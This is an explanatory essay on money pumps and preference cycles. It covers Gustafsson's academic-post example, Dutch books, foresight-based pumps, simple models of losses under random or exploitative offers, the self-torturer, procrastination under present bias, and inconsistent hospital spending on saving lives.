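# How often realistic environments offer exploitable preference cycles

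## What is a money pump?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that returns the agent to its starting point with less money. An agent is vulnerable to one when its preferences are circular, meaning that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Since the 1950s, philosophers and economists have used the idea to argue that circular preferences are irrational. The idea also raises the practical worry that an agent with such preferences will keep losing money in ordinary dealings until it changes them or runs out. Whether that happens depends on whom the agent deals with and what they offer.

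### Preferences and cycles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as an agent's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, typically made to decide what to do, where the agent can be a person or a group. Much of economics assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A preference cycle violates transitivity because the agent prefers each option in a set to the next, and the last to the first.

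A person can have cyclic preferences without being confused. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. This drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. A group can also have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose a third of a committee ranks the options A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the committee then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

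### A pump with amounts

Gustafsson's main example takes place in a dean's office in 1955. A new recruit holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers full to associate, because the extra prestige is worth more than $500, and prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But the recruit prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the loss of prestige. The dean knows these preferences and charges $20 for each change of contract.

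| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Why the recruit accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full, $5,000 | Assistant, $6,000 | Much better pay | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant, $6,000 | Associate, $5,500 | More prestige for slightly less pay | $40 |
| 3 | Associate, $5,500 | Full, $5,000 | More prestige for slightly less pay | $60 |

The recruit now holds the original contract but is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same swaps again. Refusing every swap would have left the recruit with the same contract and the $60. The result is therefore a dominated outcome, one that is worse in some respect and better in none than another outcome the agent could have reached.

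The $20 fee works only because it is no more than the recruit's premium, which is the most an agent will pay to swap what it holds for something it prefers. Gustafsson argues that a premium always exists, because preferring one thing to another means preferring it by some margin, however small. A penny is enough for an argument about rationality, but the size of the premiums matters a good deal for actual losses, because one lap of the loop can never cost the agent more than their sum. If a recruit would pay at most $20, $5 and $1 for the three swaps, the dean can make at most $26 a lap.

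A money pump can also continue only if the agent is still willing to pay some amount for the next swap, however much they have already paid. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a stamp collector pays a dealer 10 cents per swap and has lost 60 cents after two full cycles. If the collector lost all interest in swapping after losing a dollar, the dealer could make no more than a dollar.

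### Dutch books, arbitrage and bad bargains

A Dutch book is the equivalent for beliefs. It is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone is 51% confident that a statement is true and 51% confident that it is false. They will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for one that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one bet will pay out, so they spend $1.02 to receive $1. The bettor's fault is in their probabilities, whereas the recruit's is in how they rank the contracts. The bettor can also buy both bets at once, while a money pump in its usual form needs trades in sequence.

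Arbitrage is buying and selling related claims at inconsistent prices for a guaranteed profit. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* treats an agent with cyclic preferences as an arbitrage opportunity, so the dean could be said to be arbitraging the recruit. But arbitrage does not require anyone to be inconsistent. A trader can profit when a currency's price differs between two markets, even if every buyer and seller has consistent preferences.

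Most bad deals are neither pumps nor Dutch books. The buyer of a car with a hidden fault loses because the seller knew something the buyer didn't. Gustafsson excludes such cases by requiring that the exploiter know nothing about the coming offers that the agent doesn't, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. An ordinary bad decision can also lose more money than a pump or Dutch book. Hájek points out that a certain loss of one penny is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. So someone profiting from a customer's mistakes doesn't show that the customer had a preference cycle.

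### Where the argument came from

The betting version goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who remarked in passing in a 1926 essay that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability could be offered a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. The version with a preference cycle appeared in 1955 in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. It introduced a Mr. S., who faces the same three academic posts and a department head who charges $25 a swap. The paper credited the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. The name "money pump" came ten years later.

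In 1955, Davidson and colleagues mainly argued that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally, because whichever post he picks, he prefers another. The story of the department head and the swaps follows only as an illustration, and it ends before Mr. S. has paid for the last swap. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show him paying for something he could have kept for free.

### A test of rationality and a forecast of losses

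The argument has two uses, which need very different evidence. The normative use is to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson's definition of a money-pump argument requires only that otherwise rational agents who break the proposed rule would "in some possible situation" pay for something they could have kept for free, while knowing in advance what offers they faced. That situation need never occur. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis making the same point about Dutch books. Lewis conceded that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business. He objected that a person open to a Dutch book holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not it is risky.

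The predictive use is to forecast that an agent with cyclic preferences, whether a person, a firm or an AI system, will lose money. This forecast depends on how likely exploitation is, not just on whether it is possible. Hájek compares the threat of the clever bookmaker to that of a painful death in Venice. Only people who go to Venice risk dying painfully there, but a sensible traveller would want to know how likely that is before deciding to stay away. Hájek adds that most people rightly believe there are no such bookmakers in their neighbourhood.

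The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a "sure loss" is sure only if the two sides place the bets and settle them. An inconsistent bettor may never meet a bookmaker able to take advantage, and a careless bookmaker could take the wrong side of every bet and give the bettor a sure gain. Inconsistency is much more likely to lead to loss when the bettor has to quote odds and a profit-seeking opponent chooses which side to take. So the prediction that inconsistency leads to loss is true in some environments and false in others. The question of how often realistic environments offer exploitable cycles is about this prediction, and inventing more possible pumps does not answer it.

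A forecast also needs the cycle to be real and to last, which is hard to establish. Davidson and colleagues noted that a person makes choices at different times, so someone who takes A over B, then B over C, then C over A may have had a transitive ranking at each moment and changed their mind in between. Other apparent cycles come from describing the options too coarsely. Levy discusses a case from the philosopher John Broome, in which Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when the alternative is Rome. If staying at home instead of mountaineering and staying at home instead of going to Rome count as different options, the cycle disappears. Levy notes that if this kind of redescription were always allowed, no preferences could ever count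 as cyclic. Still, an observer who records three choices that seem to form a cycle may not have found anything a trader could exploit.

### Seeing the loop coming

The common objection to the money pump, which the philosopher Frederic Schick raised in 1986, is that the victim may notice the pattern and stop paying. The recruit could do this after a lap or two, and a more careful recruit would do it sooner.

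Suppose the recruit knows the dean's three offers in advance and knows that any refusal ends the meeting. For simplicity, suppose also that only the last swap costs anything, at $20. The recruit can then reason backwards. At the third offer, the recruit would pay $20 to exchange the associate post for the original full professorship, so accepting the second offer means ending up with the full professorship less $20. The recruit prefers the assistant post to that, and so would refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore a choice between the assistant post and the full professorship. The recruit takes the assistant post, refuses the second offer, and pays nothing. Gustafsson accepts that such foresight defeats the standard pump.

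The reply is to design a better pump. Gustafsson's version asks for the money first, and in the dean's office it would go like this. The dean invites the recruit to pay $20 and keep the full professorship, with no further offers. If the recruit declines, the dean offers the associate post in exchange for the full one. If the recruit declines that as well, the dean offers the assistant post, and a recruit who turns down all three keeps the full professorship for nothing. Again the recruit reasons backwards:

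- At the third offer the recruit would take the assistant post, preferring it to the full professorship.
- The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and the recruit would take associate.
- The first offer is therefore a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post. The recruit prefers the full professorship even at that price, and pays.

Here foresight causes the loss. Paying at the first step looks sensible given what would follow, and Gustafsson agrees that it is. On this account, the fault lies in the structure of the preferences, which prevents the recruit from getting the free outcome. If adding the same small sum to every option leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, a longer series of offers can push the payment above $1,000,000.

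Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, gets a similar result without backward reasoning. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and starts with a pint of each. For a small fee, an ice-cream seller offers to swap her vanilla for strawberry, her strawberry for chocolate, and her chocolate for vanilla. Each swap gives Jones something she prefers, whatever she does about the other two, so foreseeing the overall loss gives her no reason to refuse any one of them. If she accepts all three, she has the same three pints and less money. Dougherty notes that Jones's ranking of the flavours must stay the same however much ice cream she has, and that her choices must not influence one another. If turning down the first swap would lead her to turn down the rest, she does better to refuse it.

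These replies seem to me-free of any need for realism, and that is exactly why they work for the normative use.

One possible case, however elaborate, is enough to show that a preference cycle can be exploited. Elaborate cases are less useful for forecasting losses, because a real counterparty would have to supply every added condition. The dean must make the offers in a fixed order, convince the recruit that the order is fixed, and stop as promised once the recruit accepts. The scheme also fails if the recruit can decline the first offer and leave before hearing the others. The recruit could then have the full professorship for nothing, which the recruit prefers both to paying $20 and to taking the associate post.

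An agent with no foresight is easier to exploit, since the three simple swaps are enough, but the dean then has to hope that it doesn't learn from the first round. However, Cubitt and Sugden showed in *On money pumps* (2001) that behaviour can satisfy none of the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps, so an inconsistent agent could in principle meet willing exploiters and lose nothing to them.

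## What must an environment contain before a preference cycle costs anything?

The dean in the money-pump story holds all three contracts, knows the recruit's preferences, and can carry on for as long as the recruit will pay. Few real traders are so well placed. For a preference cycle to cost an agent more than the odd fee, five things have to come together:

- offers that keep coming, in an order that leads round the cycle
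- goods that the agent can hand back unused
- preferences that stay put between trades
- offers that match the cycle, by design or by chance
- a transaction cost below the premium

### Where each condition fails

Suppose the dean offers the contracts in the wrong order: the associate post, then the assistant post, then the full professorship. The recruit, who holds the full professorship, refuses the associate post, pays $20 for the assistant post, and refuses to return to the full professorship. If the dean stops there, the recruit has paid one fee for a contract they like better, which is an ordinary purchase. But if the dean repeats the list, the recruit takes the associate post on the fourth offer and the full professorship on the sixth. Completing the cycle takes six offers in the wrong order and three in the right one, so a persistent trader doesn't need to get the order right.

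An agent who plans ahead avoids the standard money pump, but Rabinowicz found in *Money Pump with Foresight* that planning ahead no longer protects the agent if the exploiter repeats every offer the agent refuses.

Gustafsson sets out a version with three offers in total. If only the return to the full professorship costs anything, the recruit will accept whatever comes third, because every offer is for something they prefer to what they hold. If they took the assistant post at the first offer, accepting the associate post at the second leads to the full professorship less $20, while refusing it leads to the associate post. They prefer the full professorship less $20, so they accept. If they refused the first offer, the dean would repeat it. Accepting would then lead to the associate post and refusing to the assistant post, so they would accept here too. The first offer is therefore a choice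 between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, so the recruit accepts it and ends up paying $20 to return to the full professorship. This requires a dean who repeats refused offers and a recruit who knows exactly how many offers are left.

The second condition, that the agent can hand the goods back, rules out many cycles. The coffee drinker with circular tastes in sugar can swap cups only until they drink one. Rabinowicz discusses a lawn that people can cross to save time. No single crossing does visible damage, but a large number ruins the grass. Someone who cares about both time and grass may prefer one crossing to none, two to one, and so on up to some large number, yet still prefer an untouched lawn to that. Nobody can sell them a return to the untouched lawn, because nobody can undo the crossings, though they may still ruin the lawn through their own choices.

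Other options were never for sale in the first place. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, imagine an investor with three possible pieces of luck:

- a gain of $800 on shares the investor bought yesterday
- a gain of $900 on a portfolio the investor rarely looks at
- a gain of $1,000 on the half of a holding that the investor kept after selling the other half yesterday

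An investor may prefer the first outcome to the second because of the pleasure of having chosen well, and the second to the third because the third brings regret at having sold. But the investor may still prefer the third to the first, because another $200 makes up for the regret. A trader can't exploit this cycle, because the outcomes depend on what the investor did yesterday, which no trader can change.

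Preferences also have to last until the next trade. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggests that human preferences are too changeable for endless pumping. On this view, an exploiter can at best run an "n-fold" pump, which works n times before the victim notices the cycle and fixes it. Finding the cycle also takes work, and if that work costs more than n rounds bring in, the exploiter has no reason to start.

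People whose preferences change can also lose money without having a preference cycle. Another commenter in the thread describes an acquaintance who would buy a games console, realise that he couldn't pay the rent, sell the console at a loss, and do much the same a few months later. He needed the cash by the time he sold, so his situation had changed between the two trades, even though they resemble a two-step pump. Other commenters blame bad budgeting or a very short planning horizon.

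The fourth condition fails if the dean has only the full and associate contracts to offer. The recruit prefers the full professorship and will make at most one swap to get it. Their preference for an assistant post over the full professorship never affects their choices.

Finally, each swap has to cost less than the agent will pay for it, counting the fee, the agent's time and any money the deal ties up. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a short forum post, points out that an agent's premium could be smaller than any payment anyone can make. A trader could try to charge less than a cent by asking for a one-in-a-million chance of a dollar, but there is a limit to how small a chance anyone can physically arrange. An agent with premiums below that limit would keep swapping round the cycle forever if swaps were free, but would stop as soon as they cost anything. The post concedes that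 such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that doesn't care which good it holds.

When the premiums differ, whether the recruit completes the cycle depends on the smallest one. With a flat transaction cost of $2 per swap, the earlier recruit with premiums of $20, $5 and $1 stops at the $1 swap, after at most two payments. An exploiter who knows the premiums can keep the cycle going by paying the recruit $1 to make that swap and charging $18 and $3, on top of the transaction cost, for the other two. The recruit then loses $26 per cycle, of which the exploiter keeps $20.

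### A model with random offers

A small model illustrates how much a preference cycle can cost. An agent holds one of three goods, A, B, or C. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay up to e for a swap it prefers. It doesn't plan ahead or learn. Offers arrive at a rate of r per period, each for one of the two goods the agent doesn't hold, picked at random. Each swap carries a fee of c.

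Whatever the agent holds, it prefers exactly one of the other two goods. If the fee c is below e, the premium it would pay to switch to the good it prefers, it accepts half of the r offers it gets per period and loses rc/2. If c is above e, it loses nothing. With ten offers per period, a fee of $1 and a premium of $2, the loss is $5 per period. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the fees might go to a broker or a delivery company that doesn't know the agent's preferences are circular.

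The fee itself is what drains the agent, so raising it increases the loss until the fee exceeds the premium and protects the agent instead. The agent loses $7.50 per period at a fee of $1.50 and $9.95 at $1.99, but nothing at $2.01. Whether a lower fee helps or hurts therefore depends on the amounts. Cutting the fee from $3 to $1 would expose this agent to a loss of $5 per period, while a further cut to 10 cents would reduce the loss to 50 cents.

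Suppose the offers come from an exploiter who knows the cycle. Every offer is for the good the agent prefers, so the agent accepts all ten, and the exploiter can charge just under $2 for each. The agent loses nearly $20 per period, four times as much as before, because it makes twice as many trades and pays about twice as much for each. The exploiter bears any cost of carrying out the trades. If each swap costs 50 cents to carry out, the agent still loses nearly $20, but the exploiter keeps only about $15.

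All of these losses recur each period until the agent runs out of money. An agent that learns loses a limited amount instead. If it has a one-in-ten chance of noticing the loop after each swap, and then fixes its preferences, it will make ten swaps on average. Random offers with a $1 fee would cost it about $10 in total. The exploiter would get just under $20, and would have to cover the cost of discovering the cycle out of that.

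### A hundred goods

The three-good model is unfavorable to the agent because every offer is for a good in the cycle. Suppose instead that there are 100 goods, each offer can be for any of the 99 the agent doesn't hold, and the agent's preferences are consistent except for one cycle of three goods.

If those three goods are at the top of the ranking, an agent that holds one of them will accept only one of the 99 possible offers. It loses rc/99 per period, or about 10 cents with the same numbers as before. An agent that starts with the worst of the 100 goods makes a little over four swaps, on average, to reach the top three. It pays for those swaps too, but a consistent agent would do the same because each swap is an improvement.

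A cycle further down the ranking stops costing the agent money once it trades for a higher-ranked good. If 48 goods rank above the three in the cycle, an agent holding one of the three will accept 49 of the 99 possible offers, and 48 of those take it out of the cycle permanently. It wastes about 2 cents on average before that happens, and the chance that it completes even one lap is less than one in 100,000. With only one good above the cycle, it wastes $1 on average before it gets that good. Only a cycle at the top keeps costing the agent money for as long as the offers last, because there is no better good to offer.

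The size of the top cycle also matters. In an example from Rabinowicz, an agent compares 100 options in 100 respects and prefers whichever of two options wins in more of them. Each option beats the one before it in 99 respects, and the first beats the last in 99 too, so all 100 form a single cycle. An option d steps further round wins in 100 − d respects, which is a majority when d is below 50. The agent therefore always prefers 49 of the other 99 options to the one it holds. If it pays the same fees as before, random offers cost it $4.95 per period, almost as much as in the world of three goods.

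| Goods and cycle | Loss to random offers with a $1 fee | Loss to an exploiter who knows the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 goods, all in the cycle | $5 per period | Nearly $20 per period |
| 100 goods, cycle of three at the top | About 10 cents per period | Nearly $20 per period |
| 100 goods, cycle of three with 48 goods above it | About 2 cents in total, if the agent starts in the cycle | Nearly $20 per period, until someone offers a better good |
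| 100 goods, all in one cycle | $4.95 per period | Nearly $20 per period |

A larger market is no protection against an exploiter who knows the cycle, because the exploiter can ignore every other good. Knowing the cycle multiplied the loss by four with three goods, and by almost 200 with 100 goods and a small cycle at the top. Real economies contain far more than 100 goods, which suggests that small cycles rarely cause large losses by accident. The main exception is probably where close substitutes are offered together, since someone who keeps switching between three phone contracts is in effect choosing among only three goods.

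### Pumps that repeat and pumps that pay once

The agent in the model ends each cycle of trades exactly where it began, so the next cycle can start at once. Armstrong, in *Money pumping*, calls this a strong money pump. In a weak money pump, the agent ends up where it would have been if it had never traded, but a lottery has been resolved along the way, so the trader needs a new one to repeat the pump.

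According to Armstrong, an agent that can compare any two options and meets some technical conditions is open to a strong pump only if its preferences are intransitive, but an agent with transitive preferences can still be open to a weak pump if it violates independence. Independence requires that a preference between two prospects stay the same when each becomes part of a larger gamble that is otherwise identical.

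For example, suppose someone has a ticket with a 25% chance of winning $3,000. They would rather have a 20% chance of $4,000, but they would also rather have $3,000 for certain than an 80% chance of $4,000. For $1, a trader offers to change the ticket's prize from $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. This makes the overall chance of $4,000 20%, so the holder accepts. If the ticket then wins the draw, the holder prefers the certain $3,000 to the 80% chance of $4,000 and pays another $1 to switch back. The holder ends up with what they would have had without the trader, minus $2 if the ticket wins or $1 if it loses.

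This costs the holder $1.25 per ticket on average, and the trader can't repeat it until the holder gets another ticket. The total loss therefore depends on how often the holder gets such tickets. Armstrong says the set-up might recur regularly or never happen again. A strong pump is limited only by how fast the trader can make offers and how long the agent's money and preferences last.

A money pump that works only once can still cause a large loss. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the worst case for beliefs. If a forecaster's prediction today differs from what it expects to predict after learning more, a bettor can offer it a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two predictions give to any one event. With limits on liability, the bettor can extract a sure loss of at most D/(1 + D)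 of the starting wealth. When D is ten percentage points, that is about 9%.

### What the options are

Whether a series of trades is a money pump depends on what the agent's preferences are about. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *a confusion about preference orderings* that going round a loop isn't bad in itself. If A, B and C describe everything the agent cares about, it loses nothing by returning to A, however often it does so. It loses only if it also cares about money and can't simply create more. Each trip round the loop then brings it back to the same good with less money.

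Whether a preference cycle costs an agent anything can also depend on how long the agent spends with each good. Suppose someone who lives in a city takes a train to the coast every Friday and another home every Sunday. Each week they end up where they started with less money, but they prefer weekends at the coast and weeks in the city, fares included, to staying in either place. An observer who recorded only the places and fares would infer that they prefer the coast to the city and the city to the coast. This cycle disappears when the options are defined as ways of spending time. One reply to nostalgebraist's post extends this to an agent that pays to go from A to B to C and back forever. Such an agent may prefer that history of the world to the alternatives, and its preferences between whole histories may contain no cycle.

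Fixing the date is one way to tell a real money pump from a traveller who pays to enjoy each place for a while. Suppose the traveller holds a voucher for next Saturday in the city. Before Saturday comes, they pay to exchange it for the same day at the coast, pay again to exchange that for the mountains, and pay a third time to get the city back. They have made three payments and hold the voucher they started with. Enjoying each place can't explain the payments, because the traveller handed each voucher back unused.

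Redescription needs a limit, as the case of Maurice's holidays showed. In the LessWrong thread on real-world pumps, one commenter suggested habitual gamblers as an example, and another replied that gamblers are paying for the gambling itself. Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He argues that it isn't rational to distinguish between paying for A and paying for A when you could have kept it for free. That limit is enough for an argument about rationality, but a forecast of losses depends on what the agent actually cares about. An agent that hates paying for something it could have kept will refuse the last swap, even if it is irrational to care about that difference.

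People may also change how they describe what they bought. In a comment below his post, Armstrong considers someone who gets nervous about uncertainty and pays a trader to remove it. He thinks most people would feel at the time that they were buying a service, but afterwards that the trader had money-pumped them, especially if it happened repeatedly.

Even when there is a real cycle, a careful description of the options can limit the loss. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give the example of three runners who race in pairs. A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.65, so a bettor who always backs the likelier winner will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose this bettor has backed A in a race against B, and a trader offers to move the bet to C for a fee. The bettor will refuse, because C isn't running. If the trader offers to change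 the race as well, so that the bettor has C against A, the swap is worth paying for because it raises the chance of winning from 55% to 65%. No other race offers a better chance, so the bettor won't pay for another swap. If the prize is $100 and each percentage point is worth $1 to the bettor, the trader can collect at most $10, however many swaps it takes.

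## Can an agent lose to its own preferences with no exploiter present?

An agent can lose money to its own cyclic preferences without an exploiter. In the simplest case, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky repeats from Steve Omohundro in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will keep taking taxis around the loop, wasting $180 a lap at $60 a ride, and the drivers don't need to know about the cycle. A taxi is available for every leg at any time, whereas the agent in the random-offer model had to wait for the right offer.

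Loops this obvious are probably rare, because most people would notice they were repeating the same three trips. Self-pumping (reaching a dominated outcome through one's own successive choices) is harder to notice when the agent never returns to the same place.

### One more notch

Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) imagines a man attached to a device that runs an electric current through his body. Its dial goes from 0, where there is no current, to 1,000, where the pain is excruciating. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but he can easily tell distant ones apart. Once a week he may try every setting, but he must then go back to the one he was on and decide whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

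In the first week, the self-torturer moves his device from setting 0 to setting 1 because the two feel the same and setting 1 comes with $10,000. He has the same reason to move up every week after that. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million but is in so much pain that, as White (2017) describes the case, he would return all the money to turn the device off. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a cycle of 1,001 settings.

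Nobody has exploited him, since whoever runs the device has paid him $10 million. Setting 1,000 is worse by his own overall ranking, but it isn't a dominated outcome, because he is richer there than at any other setting. If he could return the money and switch the device off, he would have what he started with plus 19 years of shocks, and that outcome would be dominated.

Quinn thought most people were like this in some way. Each extra bite of food is pleasant and too small to visibly change anyone's figure, but many bites together do change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes philosopher Chrisoula Andreou's similar argument about pollution. A community may value its health but also enjoy luxuries that put carcinogens into the environment. It can slowly poison itself through many small amounts of pollution, even if all its members want the same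 things.

One reply is that the self-torturer should decide in advance where to stop, and stop there. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that a rational planner considers how they will see the plan once it is over. If the man abandons his plan for another $10,000, he will have the same reason to go on next week, and he can foresee that he will regret where this leads.

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, doubts that anyone could choose a good stopping point at the start. The man can sample each shock, but he can't sample living with it or find out what a fortune is worth to someone in that much pain. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think he may not need a plan. They compare him to someone who surfs the web during a break from an important memo. One more second of surfing won't stop that person from finishing the memo, but they have to stop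 at some point, and it doesn't matter whether they chose that point beforehand.

Budolfson sets out another reply, that a rational person wouldn't have these preferences. On this view, each extra $10,000 is worth less to the man than the last, until it is no longer worth the extra pain. Suppose every notch lowers his wellbeing by one unit, while the first payment raises it by 100 units, the second by 50, the third by 33, and the nth by 100/n. The 100th payment exactly offsets the pain of its notch, so he does best to stop at about 100, with $1 million and a net gain of about 419 units. At setting 1,000 he would be about 251 units worse off than if he had never started. These preferences contain no cycle, because he is better off at 100 than at 101.

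But a man with these consistent values could still turn the dial to 1,000, so denying the cycle changes the explanation of the loss without preventing it. Each notch after the 100th comes with $10,000 and leaves him worse off by at most one unit, which he can't feel, but together these notches leave him about 670 units worse off. Budolfson also considers a person who starts exactly at the best setting and gets a single chance to move up one notch for $10,000. Accepting might seem reasonable, even for someone who knows that the next setting is slightly worse overall.

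### Putting it off

The self-torturer's preferences stay the same throughout. People can also lose because their preferences change, usually because of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is happening now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who always plans to save for retirement but, at each opportunity, prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence.

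*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) uses a simple model of this. A person counts present costs and benefits in full and multiplies all later ones by β, a number between 0 and 1. In the main example, β is ½ and someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays, missing that day's film at the local cinema. The films get better each week, so missing them costs 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward comes later and is the same whenever they write the report.

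If this person doesn't foresee their own present bias, the four weeks go like this:

- In week 1, writing the report costs 3, while writing it next week seems to cost half of 5, or 2.5. They go to the film and plan to write the report next week.
- In week 2, writing it costs 5, but waiting another week seems to cost only 4. They change the plan.
- In week 3, writing it costs 8 and waiting seems to cost 6.5. They change the plan again.
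- In week 4 they have to write it, and they miss the best film, at a cost of 13.

The three delays add 2, 3 and 5 to the cost, making it 10 higher than if the person had written the report at once. Nobody receives the 10. In all four weeks, they would rather have the report done in week 1 than in week 4. But their preferences within any one week are transitive. In week 1, for example, they rank week 2 first, then week 1, week 3 and week 4. A test for cycles would find none if the person answered all its questions on the same day.

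If the person can predict these changes of mind, they know that in week 3 they would put the report off until week 4. In week 2 they are therefore choosing between a cost of 5 now and a cost of 13 in two weeks, which feels like 6.5, so they write the report. In week 1 they can go to the film because they know they will write the report the following week. Foresight reduces the cost from 13 to 5, though for someone without present bias it would be only 3.

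A person can lose even more on a project that they can abandon halfway. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) studies projects with two stages that pay nothing until both are complete. Suppose the first stage costs 4, the second costs 12, and the finished project brings in 10 a week indefinitely. Again β is ½, and the person doesn't foresee their bias or discount the future in any other way. Starting now instead of next week feels 2 units more costly, but it brings the income forward by a week, which feels worth 5, so they start.

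Finishing now instead of next week feels 6 units more burdensome and brings the same 5 units of gain, so every week they decide to finish the following week. The 4 units they already spent are wasted, and they never receive the income.

The order of the costs matters. If the expensive stage came first, this person would never start and would at least save the 4. If each stage cost 8, they would complete both. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that people who can divide the work themselves tend to leave as much as possible for the second stage, which makes them more likely to start a project and abandon it. People who fully foresee their present bias never start a project they won't finish.

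### One budget, several prices for a life

An agent can also waste resources by making inconsistent decisions. Yudkowsky's example is Robert, a hospital administrator from a psychology experiment published in 2000, who can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Yudkowsky gives Robert other ways to save lives, including a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three people. To save as many lives as he can, Robert has to act as if he put the same price on each life.

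Suppose the hospital leaves these choices to its departments. The transplant department will pay up to $1 million to save a life, but the kidney department will pay no more than $30,000. The transplant department buys the liver for $1 million and saves one person. The kidney department turns down ten dialysis machines, which cost $1 million in total, because that comes to about $33,000 for each life saved. If the hospital had bought the machines instead of the liver, it would have saved 30 people instead of one.

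The two departments could decide on the same morning without speaking to each other. Their choices do imply a cycle, since the hospital prefers one life to $1 million, $1 million to 30 lives, and presumably 30 lives to one. But the hospital loses the other 29 lives without making any trades or being led around that cycle. A speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* concedes a related point, that an agent nobody can pump for money may still pass up free money.

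A hospital can avoid this waste without valuing every life equally. It might count one child as equal to several old people, as long as it uses the same ratio in every decision. Suppose instead that it gives up saving eight old people in order to save two children. Elsewhere it gives up saving one child to save two old people, and another child to save three. It has saved the same number of children as before and three fewer old people, which is a dominated outcome whatever ratio it uses. Yudkowsky uses the same numbers for a trader who ends up with the orange she started with and three fewer apples.

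Some apparent inconsistencies are harmless. A hospital with $4 million left can't buy a $5 million programme that saves 15 people, and may reasonably spend the money on one that saves eight.

In practice, the price of saving a year of life varies widely. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 interventions. The median medical intervention cost $19,000 per year of life saved, while the median for toxin control was $2.8 million. At those prices, the money that buys one year of life through toxin control would buy almost 150 through medicine.

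This gap doesn't show how many lives anyone could save by moving money. An intervention with a high cost per year of life saved wastes nothing if nobody funds it, and the average cost of a programme may be a poor guide to the cost of expanding it. NCPA, a think tank, put heart transplants at $158,000 per year of life, and radiation controls at certain phosphorus plants at $5.4 million. But spending less on the phosphorus plants wouldn't produce more donor hearts. Heinzerling, in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, also objects that the research depends on controversial moral judgements about whose life is worth saving. And hospitals and regulators have separate budgets, so a difference in what they spend per year of life needn't mean that either is inconsistent.

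### Looking ahead or keeping to a plan

How much an agent loses in a series of choices depends on how it chooses. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the last. A far-sighted agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account. A plan-keeping agent picks the best plan at the start and follows it, even if it later prefers something else. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, like Bratman, argue that keeping to a plan like this can be rational.

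The myopic self-torturer ends up at 1,000. A far-sighted one can do much better. Suppose he would accept the pain of moving up by as many as 300 settings in return for the money, but would refuse any larger rise. From 700 or above, he would carry on to the top. At 699 he would stop, because going on would take him to the top, a rise of 301. Below 699, he therefore has to treat 699 as the top, and the same reasoning gives further stopping points at 398 and 97. Starting from 0, he goes up to 97 and stops with $970,000. He would rather be at 98, but he knows that from there he would carry on to 398.

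This takes a lot of foresight, and the stopping point is rather arbitrary. If the dial went up to 1,200, the same man would stop at 297. A plan-keeper can choose any stopping point and doesn't have to predict hundreds of later choices, but he must turn down $10,000 to avoid a difference he can't feel.

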